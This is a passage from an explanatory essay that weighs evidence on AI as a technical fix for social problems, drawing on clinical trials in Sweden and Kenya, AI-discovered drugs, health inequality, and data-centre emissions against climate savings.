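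In the AI Now Institute's *AI for Good*, the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane says that United Nations development goals such as eliminating hunger, ending gender violence and widening access to education require political will and negotiation, and that AI tools "simply do not solve these problems". González-Bailón (2026), in *The Hardest Part Is Always People*, similarly argues that good design cannot guarantee that information systems serve collective goals, so people have to keep control over how priorities are set.

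Alvin Weinberg knew that social problems were harder to define than engineering ones, and saw this as a reason to look for technical fixes. In the lecture *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) pointed to nuclear reactors and space radar as proof that large, organised research efforts could solve the hardest technical problems. If someone could turn part of a social problem into a technical one, society might make progress without first changing millions of minds.

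Road deaths show the appeal of technical fixes. Around 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads in the late 1960s. Teaching everyone to drive carefully would take a long time, and redesigning the transport system would take longer, but carmakers could start building safer cars straight away. Weinberg, quoted by Newberry, admitted that such fixes "do not get to the heart of the problem". Brookings' *Can We Design A Good Technical Fix?* restates his defence that they could at least relieve the pain while people worked out more complete solutions. This argument is strong when the alternative is to wait, because delay also harms people.

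Weinberg noticed that riots in American cities usually broke out in hot weather, so he wrote to President Lyndon Johnson's science adviser to suggest air conditioners for people living in slums. An article in Technology and Society calls it ludicrous to think that air conditioners could solve problems created by centuries of racial discrimination, though it grants that a poor tenant might be glad to have one, especially if someone else paid the electricity bill.

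A safer car protects people whatever caused the crash, and nearly everyone wants fewer deaths. With the riots, people disagreed about the goal. Air conditioners might have satisfied an official who wanted quiet streets without bringing a resident any closer to fair treatment. The philosopher Arne Naess had this kind of case in mind when he complained that enthusiasm for fixes tends to favour existing arrangements and rests on hidden assumptions about what is "reasonable" (recounted by Johnston in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2018).

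Technology can sometimes make a social problem easier to solve by reducing the cost people are fighting over. Countries in climate talks have traditionally argued over who should pay for cutting emissions. *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, sets out the argument that if clean technology becomes cheaper than dirty fuel, every country will want it and there will be no burden to share. Two countries that cannot agree on how to split a $100 billion bill may find it easier to split a $10 billion one, and if the clean option saves money, they need no agreement at all. Amodei expects AI research to help in this way, though he adds that social factors will still matter.

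A better tool usually still leaves some people worse off. When solar power gets cheap, coal miners lose their jobs, and a government has to decide whether to compensate them. Politics can also hold back the tool itself. Nuclear power, Weinberg's most ambitious fix, was supposed to get around politics, but Amodei now lists it among the technologies that have had much less impact because of regulation or misplaced fears. And some goods cannot become plentiful. Only a tenth of pupils can be in the top tenth of the class, however good the tutoring.

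### Diversion from known remedies

The argument about diversion is that even if an AI project might do some good, the same money and effort could do more elsewhere. In the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), Birhane urges governments to support smaller, community-based work instead of putting resources into models driven by big technology companies. The Skoll Foundation's *Will Artificial Intelligence End Global Poverty?* gives an example from farming. Drip irrigation already saves water, and many small farmers in sub-Saharan Africa have shallow groundwater nearby, but they can't afford the equipment to reach it, so an algorithm that controls irrigation more precisely is of little use to them.

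Evidence that AI has taken money from pumps, nurses or teachers is much thinner. The best examples come from the interviews by Majumdar and colleagues. One researcher visited a wildlife organisation where a senior official loved the idea of using AI in conservation, but the rangers said they needed better shoes and better guns, because the poachers were better armed. Another described an industry partner that lost interest in a joint project and turned to generative AI after ChatGPT appeared. However, nobody showed that the money for AI would otherwise have gone to shoes, and in the second case one AI project lost out to another.

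Funding in this field also looks small. Majumdar and colleagues cite a finding that 55 per cent of projects receive less than 250,000 dollars. If that share holds for 600 projects, 330 of them together received less than 83 million dollars. Rich countries give well over 100 billion dollars a year in foreign aid. The remaining projects may have received far more, and staff time at a small charity can be scarcer than money.

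A new tool can divert attention from existing services more easily than it can divert money. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, examined an American emergency line that had begun to accept text messages in 55 languages through machine translation. The city already provided human interpreters for voice calls, and staff at the centre said they always preferred a call, but one local news report presented the text service as a replacement for interpreters. An Arabic speaker and a Nepali speaker both had difficulty when they tried the new service. For example, local Nepali speakers nearly always text in Latin letters, but the system could read only the Devanagari script.

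The translator looks like an improvement when compared with no service at all, but not when compared with a qualified interpreter on the telephone. The choice of comparison also matters for the claim that a flawed AI tutor is better than no support. Whether any caller was worse off with the translator depends on how many sent a text when they could safely have phoned. Court and colleagues found that nobody was regularly checking even whether the tool sped up responses.

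Hype can also bring money to dull but useful work. Frontier Tech Hub's *On the Frontier of AI* describes a health team that pitched an ambitious predictive AI project and ended up building the basic data system that health workers needed. The team then won further funding from the Philippine government. A request for better records alone might not have attracted the first grant.

A proper test for diversion would compare similar ministries or charities that did and did not adopt AI, and check whether spending on ordinary services fell in those that did. None of these cases includes such a comparison, so the worry is reasonable but not yet well measured. Funders can still reduce the risk. Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development?* advises them to pay for local staff and infrastructure along with the AI tools, and not to prefer a project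 just because it is new.

### When does a technological fix work?

Since some fixes clearly do work, it would help to know in advance which ones are likely to. Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University and the economist Richard Nelson proposed three rules in the journal *Nature* in December 2008. They wanted to help officials decide where to invest, according to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, because people often oversell technology as a cure for social ills. The rules can be put roughly as follows:

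1. The technology must largely embody the link between cause and effect, so that it works in much the same way wherever people use it.
2. People must be able to measure its success in ways that few of them dispute.
3. Research should improve a standard technical core that already exists, because starting without one is far less likely to succeed.

Sarewitz and Nelson tested the rules on childhood vaccination and the teaching of reading. Hill explains in *Three rules for technological fixes* that researchers have studied both at length, but that innovation from this research has improved vaccination much more than the teaching of reading.

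Vaccination has saved a very large number of lives. A vaccine acts mostly inside the child's body, so although it has to be kept cold and injected, a nurse in a struggling clinic can give the same protection as one in a famous hospital. Doctors can count how many children fall ill, and hardly anyone wants that number to rise. Researchers developing a new vaccine can also build on methods that already work.

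The results of any reading method depend on the teacher, the other pupils and what happens at home, so a method that succeeds in one school can disappoint in the next. Experts have argued for decades about how to teach reading and what to test, because a child may sound out words correctly without understanding them. No agreed method works almost everywhere, so researchers have no shared starting point to improve on year after year.

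The first rule partly answers Toyama, because a technology that produces the intended result by itself depends less on weak institutions. The second rule excludes cases like the air conditioners, where people could not agree on what would count as success. A cancer drug could meet all three rules and still face bottlenecks, such as years of trials. A problem can also deserve money even if it fails the rules, because children need to learn to read whether or not a standard teaching method exists. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz suggest using the rules to screen technologies, as one stage in a longer process of choosing among them and making policy.

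Teaching children to read may also be becoming more like vaccination. *Chatbots for the bottom 4bn* describes a study of 10,000 pupils in Kenya by the economist Michael Kremer and others. A chain of cheap private schools hired teachers with modest qualifications and gave them detailed scripts for each lesson on tablet computers. After two years, the pupils had mastered nearly a year's worth more of the curriculum than pupils in normal schools. The scripts put more of the teaching into the technology and gave the chain a standard lesson that it could test and improve. The chain may also have run its schools better in other ways, so the tablets may not account for all of the gain. An AI tutor could put still more of the teaching into software, but someone would still have to get the children to school and keep them working.

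## What has AI done for health?

The public hopes for more from AI in medicine than in any other field, and doctors are used to testing new methods on large groups of people before adopting them. A study of medical AI may measure how well it does in an exam, whether doctors make better decisions with its help, whether their patients recover, or whether fewer people die across a whole population. Each result is closer to what patients care about than the one before, and harder to obtain.

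Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, note that the best language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, often beat doctors on written tests, but that these gains "have yet to translate into measurable benefits" in real care. A written case supplies the relevant facts, while in a clinic somebody has to ask the right question and then act on the answer. The sepsis tool described in the last section did far worse in hospitals than in its maker's own tests.

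### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

One of the largest trials of medical AI tested it on mammograms, the X-rays doctors use to look for breast cancer. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two ways of reading their scans. In a randomised trial like this one, chance decides who gets which method, so researchers can credit a large enough difference in results to the method and not to the kind of people who chose it. Public bodies and a cancer charity paid for the trial.

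In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, AI assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them spot suspicious areas. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the AI group had 53,043 women and the control group had 52,872.

Screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the control group. False alarms were no more common with AI, since 98.5 per cent of the women without cancer got the all-clear in both groups. The radiologists also had less reading to do. The website ecancer reported in January 2026 that interim results had shown a 44 per cent reduction.

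The detection figures are percentages of a total that includes both the cancers found at screening and the "interval cancers", which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next, or within two years of the last one. By our calculation from the published rates, screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, while doctors diagnosed about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. This makes the detection figures look a little less impressive, because AI helped to find nearly 80 more cancers at screening but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers.

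A higher detection rate does not by itself mean that patients are better off. The women were assigned at random, so both groups should have started with roughly the same number of cancers. Some of the extra cancers detected would probably have been found at the next screening, so these patients were treated a year or two sooner. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Harmless cancers are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because detection improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue.

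Interval cancers, the ones that screening failed to catch in time, are a better guide. Women often discover them through symptoms, after the tumour has grown. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76 without it. That difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show only that AI was no more than 20 per cent worse than two radiologists, and the result narrowly met that test. The AI group also had fewer of the more worrying interval cancers, such as larger tumours (38 against 48), but the researchers reported these counts only as a description.

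The trial showed that radiologists with AI find more cancers with less work, and that they probably don't miss more of the dangerous ones. Nobody knows yet whether fewer women will die. Many women with breast cancer live for a decade or more after diagnosis, so deaths take a long time to count, and with around 400 cancers in each group, even this trial may be too small to detect a difference. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* therefore went further than the evidence when it called this the first time AI had been shown to improve outcomes for breast cancer patients.

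### An AI adviser in Kenyan clinics

In Kenya, most people who visit a local clinic see a clinical officer instead of a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has built a tool called AI Consult to check their work. The tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the officer's notes during the visit, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must look at a red alert before going on, but can ignore the advice.

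Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. They asked 108 doctors, who did not know which visits had involved AI, to review the notes from 5,666 of the visits. The clinicians with AI made 16 per cent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 per cent fewer in treatment. These figures imply that about 49 per cent of visits with AI still contained a treatment error, compared with about 57 per cent of visits without it.

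The tool's effect depended heavily on how Penda introduced it. In the first weeks, treatment errors fell by only 4 per cent, which could have been chance. The effect tripled after Penda made the software more reliable and encouraged staff to use it. A few years earlier, automatic reminders that used no language model had helped Penda raise its compliance with national guidelines from 40 per cent to over 90 within a year. Penda was already good at improving itself, and Toyama would expect organisations like that to gain most from new technology.

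Patients in the two groups reported similar results. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others. The gap was not statistically significant, and fewer than four in ten patients answered the follow-up call. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI, which also chose the reviewers. The reviewers saw only the notes, so software that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes will make their care look better even if the treatment is the same.

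A later randomised trial at the same clinics partly settled the question. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI and followed 9,691 of their patients for two weeks. An expert panel judged that treatment had failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had AI (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians did not (2.0 per cent).

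Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI after adjusting for the clinic and the officer, although the raw rate was slightly higher. The reversal probably arose because some clinics' patients were split very unevenly between the two groups. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group, while another contributed 90 and 585. The adjusted result was not statistically significant. It is consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible.

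The trial might have missed a real benefit because few patients got worse in either group, which left little room for improvement. Two weeks is also too short to see the effects of, say, treating high blood pressure, and Agweyu and colleagues mention an estimate that detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. But the officers with AI were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure in adults or malnutrition in children, the sort of diagnoses that should lead to better health later.

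The quality of the notes improved again, and reviewers were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the officer had AI. But the officers often disregarded its warnings. The experts examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 per cent at least mostly safe and appropriate, yet the officers had followed the advice fully in only 20 per cent of cases and ignored it in 23 per cent. The experts judged that 72 per cent of the officers' responses were not justified. More accurate advice would not help much if busy people keep ignoring it.

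Requiring officers to follow the tool's recommendations would also be risky. *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support* (2026), another study led by Agweyu, found harmful recommendations in 7.8 per cent of visits, and 67 of those 115 recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 8.0 per cent of visits, the tool led the clinician to remove a risk present in the original notes. Models newer than GPT-4o may well do better, and Agweyu and colleagues describe their trial as a benchmark for one moment in time.

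Averages can also hide cases that matter a great deal to one family. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a clinician named Njeri credited AI Consult with catching a child's heart problem. "That child would have just gone home," she said. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. A few catches like this would barely change a trial's failure rate. But people tend not to tell reporters about the times the software gave them bad advice, so the trial is still better evidence.

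Trials like this are rare. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes this one as one of the first anywhere to test generative AI by patients' outcomes instead of by clinicians' performance or simulated cases. Agweyu and colleagues cite two other randomised trials from 2026, one of a chatbot for primary care and one of a chatbot that helps patients move from a local doctor to a specialist. The text messages for pregnant women in Kenya, mentioned in the last section, are still among the more encouraging results from a poor country.

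### New drugs

As of 18 November 2026, no drug discovered by AI had full approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. A new drug normally has to get through three phases of human trials before the agency will consider it. The tracker gives the FDA's figures for each phase.

| Phase | People | Main question | Usual length | Share of drugs that move on |
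|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300–3,000 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 1–4 years | 25–30% |

Multiplied together, the shares in the last column imply that only about 6 in 100 drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases. AI has so far helped mostly with Phase 1. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase 1, well above the usual rate. About 40 per cent passed Phase 2, close to the historical average, though the sample was small.

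Raising the Phase 1 success rate from 70 to 85 per cent would get about 8 drugs in 100 through, and even a perfect Phase 1 record would get only 9 through. Doubling the Phase 2 success rate would get nearly 13 through. Phase 2 is where researchers first find out whether a drug works against the disease, and a well-made molecule is not enough to ensure that it does.

The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. In June 2026 it beat an approved rival in a Phase 3 trial. More than 35 per cent of patients taking it got completely clear skin within 16 weeks, over two and a half times the rate for the rival. The FDA has since accepted Takeda's application for review. HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026) says the application rests on Phase 3 results from nearly 3,000 people. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis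 blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) says the FDA is expected to decide in mid-March 2027.

Sources disagree about how much of this success is due to AI. BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* credits AI in its headline. But IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) says that the two companies behind the molecule began work around 2016, relied heavily on physics-based simulations, and chose a protein that another company was also pursuing and later showed to be a good target. If the FDA approves the pill on time, its development will have taken about 11 years.

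The label fits rentosertib better, because Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the drug's target and its molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients in China, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is promising, but the trial was very small. The Phase 3 trial, which gave its first dose in September 2026, will follow 320 patients for a year.

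Other candidates have disappointed. Bilodeau's *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026) reports that a Verge Genomics drug for the nerve disease ALS got no further than an early trial. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) reports that a Recursion drug for a disorder of the brain's blood vessels proved safe but showed little sign of working. Most drugs fail, so a few failures prove little about AI, except that it has not removed the usual risk.

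AI can also contribute to a treatment without discovering a drug. Merck and Moderna use it to choose targets in each patient's tumour, and combine the resulting treatment with an existing cancer medicine. The companies have announced that their Phase 3 trial met its goals for keeping the cancer from returning. This may be the strongest evidence so far that a treatment involving AI helps people with cancer, although the trial tested the whole treatment and didn't measure how much the AI added. Primack and Rychlewski (2026) mention it as an exception in *AI is not yet driving drug development*. They report that venture capitalists have put more than 40 billion dollars into AI drug companies this decade, and that very few of the medicines have got beyond Phase 2.

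AI has done a lot for molecule design but little for Phase 2 trials. Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, argues that this is because AI learns best where feedback is fast, cheap and reliable. A laboratory can quickly test whether a molecule sticks to a protein, and researchers already know of more than a million molecules that do this or something similar, but only a few thousand drugs are on the market. Knowing which protein to target is harder. Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, compares the current situation to making good keys for the wrong locks. The only definitive test of whether a protein is the right target is a trial in patients.

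The biomarkers that Amodei hopes for could shorten some of these trials, but Shaywitz argues that companies may be slow to develop them because a proven biomarker also helps competitors. A company that patents a new molecule, by contrast, can keep most of the profit. Because of this spillover, public funders may have to pay for developing biomarkers.

Running a trial also takes time. The investor Bijan Salehizadeh told Primack and Rychlewski that he expected AI to help with statistics and paperwork, but not with the "big stuff" of setting up trials at hundreds of hospitals and enrolling patients. Part of the delay is deliberate, since regulators want to know that a drug is safe before millions of people take it.

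The record so far is a poor guide to what today's AI can do, because the drugs now in late trials were started with software from several years ago. Current models may be much better at picking targets. We will find out when drugs aimed at those targets reach Phase 2, which for most is still years away.

### Income, housing and access to care

Many sceptics think that drugs and scans are the wrong focus. They say that people fall ill mostly because they are poor, live in bad housing or cannot get care, and that AI changes none of this.

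There is good evidence that social conditions strongly affect health. The economist Raj Chetty and colleagues compared American tax and death records in *The Association Between Income and Life Expectancy in the United States* (2016). They found that the richest 1 per cent of men lived almost 15 years longer than the poorest 1 per cent, and the richest 1 per cent of women 10 years longer than the poorest. Some of this gap must exist because illness reduces income, as sick people often lose their jobs, and some of it comes from habits such as smoking.

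Housing has been tested more fairly, and few medical AI tools have shown a comparable result. In the 1990s the American government used a lottery to offer some families in public housing vouchers to move to less poor neighbourhoods. Jens Ludwig and colleagues reported in *Neighborhoods, Obesity, and Diabetes* (2011) that, ten years or more later, extreme obesity and signs of diabetes were each over four percentage points less common among women who had received the offer.

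The evidence on access to care is more mixed. Oregon used a lottery in 2008 to give poor adults health insurance, and *The Oregon Experiment*, by Katherine Baicker and colleagues (2013), found less depression and far fewer ruinous bills after about two years, but no significant improvement in blood pressure or cholesterol. In a much larger experiment, the American tax office sent letters about insurance to randomly chosen households without it. Jacob Goldin and colleagues calculated in *Health Insurance and Mortality* (2021) that the letters prevented one death for every 1,648 middle-aged people who got one.

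The sceptics are right that income and housing affect health, and that AI in a clinic doesn't change either. The word "mostly" is harder to justify, because these studies don't divide ill health into a social share and a medical share, and the two often work together, as when a poor patient gets a diagnosis but can't afford the pills. Medical care also makes more difference in some places than in others. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that, in low- and middle-income countries, 60 per cent of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached the health system. The care they received wasn't good enough, which is the problem a tool like AI Consult is meant to address.

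Still, one result from the Kenyan trial supports the sceptics. Of the patients who learned they had high blood pressure, only 24 per cent in the control group and 17 per cent in the AI group started treatment. Agweyu and colleagues do not say why. Some officers may have wanted a second reading first, and some patients may have lacked the money. Whatever the reason, a better diagnosis would have done little for the patients who did not start treatment.

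Researchers have largely not measured whether AI has widened or narrowed access to care. The Kenyan trial could not show whether AI brings care to people who had none, because everyone in it had already reached a private clinic in or near the capital. The Swedish trial could not show this either, because every woman in it was already in a screening programme. Giving radiologists fewer scans to read could help a country that is short of radiologists, but only if it has the X-ray machines. AI can also direct care away from people who need it, as a racially biased algorithm did in American hospitals.

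There is reason for hope because sub-Saharan Africa has few doctors and AI is cheap. The region has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, against 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, so anything that lets a clinical officer do more of a doctor's work could make a large difference. In the Kenyan trial, GPT-4o cost about four cents per patient, and patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics. The model's price is therefore unlikely to keep AI out of rural clinics, but they would also need electronic records, a reliable connection and a clinical officer with time to read the alerts.

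## Does AI help or harm the climate?

Researchers can't run a trial of AI's effect on the climate, as they can for an AI tool meant to help patients, so arguments about it compare two estimates. The estimate of emissions from data centres is fairly reliable because someone has to pay for the electricity. The estimate of emissions that AI might help everyone else avoid depends mostly on how people decide to use AI.

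### Electricity and emissions from data centres

Most of the figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy use. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 485 billion kilowatt-hours, of electricity in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before. In November 2026 the agency projected that data centres would use roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Use by data centres built for AI is growing faster, and the IEA expects it to triple between 2025 and 2030.

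The world used 28,200 TWh of electricity in 2025 and will use 33,600 TWh in 2030, according to IEA figures in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Data centres' share would therefore rise from 1.7 to 3 per cent, and they would cause just under a tenth of the growth in demand.

The emissions depend on where the power comes from. A modern gas plant emits roughly 400 grams of carbon dioxide (CO2) per kilowatt-hour and a coal plant about 900, while wind, solar and nuclear plants emit almost none as they run. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) gives the power mix that the IEA expects in three large markets by 2030. The table shows how much CO2 would result if the world's data centres drew 1,000 TWh entirely from each source or mix.

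| Power source | Grams of CO2 per kWh | Million tonnes of CO2 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Coal only | 900 | 900 |
| China's mix (nearly half coal) | about 450 | about 450 |
| Gas only | 400 | 400 |
| American mix (60% gas) | 240 | 240 |
| European Union's mix (70% renewable) | 120 | 120 |
| Wind, solar or nuclear only | near 0 | near 0 |

The Chinese and American rows include only coal and gas, so the real figures would be higher. The European row counts all non-renewable power as gas, so the real figure would be lower because some of that power is nuclear.

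The IEA expects data centres' electricity use to double by 2030 but their emissions to rise by only 70 per cent, because power is getting cleaner. In 2025, the IEA's *AI and climate change* put their emissions at about 180 million tonnes a year, or 0.5 per cent of all CO2 from burning fuel. A 70 per cent rise would bring them to roughly 310 million tonnes, still less than 1 per cent of the total. But data centres, road transport and aviation are among the few sectors whose emissions the agency expects to grow up to 2030.

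These totals cover all data centre work, including work unrelated to AI. They leave out backup generators and, according to e-mc2.gr's *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels*, the making of chips, steel and cement.

Local effects can also differ from the world average. American developers who don't want to wait for a grid connection are building their own gas plants, and the IEA thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plants may power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Running non-stop, 27 gigawatts of gas plants would produce about 240 TWh a year and emit around 95 million tonnes of CO2. Dotson describes modelling by the Union of Concerned Scientists in which gas meets most of the new American demand under current policies, while solar and wind could meet most of it under better ones.

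Some technology companies' own emissions have grown too. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) report in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that Google's emissions were 51 per cent higher in 2024 than in 2019, even though the company used energy more efficiently and bought more renewable power.

### How much could AI save?

The IEA has also looked at ways people already use AI to save energy, such as choosing better routes for vehicles (5 to 10 per cent less fuel), controlling heating and cooling in large buildings (around 10 per cent less energy) and improving the fuel mix in cement plants (just over 2 per cent). It estimates that if such uses became widespread in industry, transport and buildings, they would cut CO2 emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035. IEA analysts writing for RiEnergia put this at around 5 per cent of energy-related emissions, which is far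 more than data centres emit but much less than climate goals require.

The agency now expects data centres to emit about 350 million tonnes in 2035. A quarter of the possible saving would offset that. If AI grew much faster and data centres emitted 500 million tonnes, the highest figure in the agency's 2025 analysis, offsetting their emissions would take a little over a third of the possible saving.

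Even a quarter is not guaranteed. The IEA warned that there was "currently no momentum" to ensure widespread adoption and that the total effect in 2035 could be marginal. Lack of digital skills was the largest barrier in its survey of energy companies for its 2026 report. Access to data was another, since open data policies cover only 10 per cent of the world's electricity consumption. Eco-Business describes the situation in *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

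The economist Nicholas Stern, who led the British government's 2006 review of the economics of climate change, and his colleagues made a much larger estimate. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) examined power, food and road transport, which together produce nearly half of global emissions. It estimated that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year by 2035, according to LSE's *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually*. CO2-equivalent also counts other greenhouse gases, such as methane.

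Stern and colleagues assumed that clean technologies spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as the market fills up. AI speeds up adoption by making a technology cheaper, more attractive or easier to get. For example, better forecasts of sun and wind help a grid take more renewable power, and AI might find cheaper materials for car batteries. The reduction in emissions is the difference between emissions with and without AI's effect on adoption.

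Small assumptions matter a great deal with this method. A simple S-curve has the formula

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5 × (year − midpoint)))

where the midpoint is the year in which half the market has switched. If the midpoint is 2035, the technology has 50 per cent of the market that year. If AI brings the midpoint forward by one year, the share in 2035 is 62 per cent, and if it brings it forward by two years, 73 per cent. One extra year of assumed progress nearly doubles the gain. Past technologies can suggest the shape of the curve, but how far AI will shift it is largely a judgement about the future.

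The two estimates differ mainly in what they count. The IEA left out any breakthroughs AI might bring. Stern and colleagues included cheaper batteries and improvements in the taste and texture of meat substitutes, so the saving would be smaller if people didn't give up much meat. Stern and colleagues also left out some benefits, such as progress in one sector speeding up another.

| Estimate | Year | Million tonnes a year |
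|---|---|---|
| Emissions from data centres (IEA) | about 2024 | 180 |
| Emissions from data centres (IEA) | 2035 | 350 |
| The same, with very fast growth (RiEnergia) | 2035 | 500 |
| Possible cut from existing uses of AI (IEA) | 2035 | 1,400 |
| Possible cut in power, food and road transport (LSE) | 2035 | 3,200–5,400 |

The first three rows cover things that exist or are being built, and the last two cover things that people could choose to do. To show that a possible cut has happened, somebody has to measure emissions and show that they would have been higher without AI. If an office installs an AI heating controller and burns 10 per cent less gas than last winter, the cause may be the software, a mild January or staff working from home. The owner could find out by switching the controller on and off in alternate weeks. It is much harder to find out whether AI sped up the spread of electric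 cars across a continent.

### Joshi's audit of the evidence

In *The AI Climate Hoax* (2026), the energy analyst Ketan Joshi collected 154 claims that AI benefits the climate, made by companies such as Google and Microsoft and institutions including the IEA. He sorted the claims by the type of AI involved and checked the sources they cited. Only 26 per cent cited published academic papers, and 36 per cent cited nothing, according to Climate Action Against Disinformation's *36% of claims that AI benefits the climate*.

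Stand.earth's *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* (2026) stated in its headline that 74 per cent of the industry's claims were "unproven". That is too strong, because the figure counts every claim that did not cite an academic paper, even if the company had measured its own savings properly. A claim that cites a good paper may still be unproven, if the paper deals only with possible cuts. Stand.earth and other environmental groups commissioned the audit behind the figure, so its sponsors had a view before it began.

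More importantly, Joshi found that most of the claims concerned older kinds of machine learning, such as programs that forecast electricity demand, rather than the chatbots and video generators behind much of the growth in data centres. He found no example of ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot producing a "material, verifiable, and substantial" cut in emissions. Dotson similarly argues that specialised climate tools will only ever use a small fraction of the new computing capacity.

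If they are right, we could have most of AI's possible savings without most of the data centres, so it is misleading to subtract the data centres' emissions from those savings and call the result AI's net effect. Stern and colleagues compare the savings they estimate with AI's total emissions. That is a strict test of whether the savings are larger, but it doesn't show that they require all that computing.

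However, language models may help the climate indirectly. Energy companies told the IEA that they lacked digital skills, and language models are now very good at writing software. A small grid operator that could never hire a team of programmers may be able to build a forecasting tool with a chatbot's help. That would connect the two kinds of AI. An audit of published claims would probably miss such cases, and nobody has yet measured how common they are.

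### Rebound effects and oil

When something becomes more efficient, it usually becomes cheaper, and people then use more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect. If AI helps drivers use 10 per cent less fuel per kilometre but they drive 5 per cent further as a result, they use 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945 of the original fuel, so about half of the saving is lost. If they drive 11 per cent further, almost all of it is lost. The IEA worries about a similar case, in which driverless cars are so convenient that people stop taking the bus.

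AI's own electricity use shows how easily demand can grow faster than efficiency. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025. Running 15 times as many tasks of the same kind would produce that result, but people have also moved on to heavier tasks, such as generating video, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a short text answer. Only part of the growth is a rebound in the strict sense, because many of these uses are new.

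A rebound can also occur across the whole economy. The IEA estimates that economic growth from AI could raise global energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035, and that well-documented uses of AI could by then save about 3 per cent of the energy people consume. The two effects could roughly cancel out, although the growth would also make people richer.

AI can help the oil and gas industry pollute less. Much of the industry's methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, escapes through leaks, which AI can spot in satellite data so that crews can repair them sooner. But companies also use AI to interpret seismic surveys, decide where to drill and keep wells running, which makes oil cheaper to produce.

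Burning a barrel of oil releases about 0.4 tonnes of CO2. If AI allowed a company to sell an extra million barrels a year, burning them would release 400,000 tonnes. The net increase would be smaller if other producers then sold less. Stern and colleagues left out both rebound effects and AI's effect on high-emission activities, so their figure is an estimate of how much AI could cut emissions if people used it for the climate, not a forecast of its overall effect.

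### Is the obstacle political?

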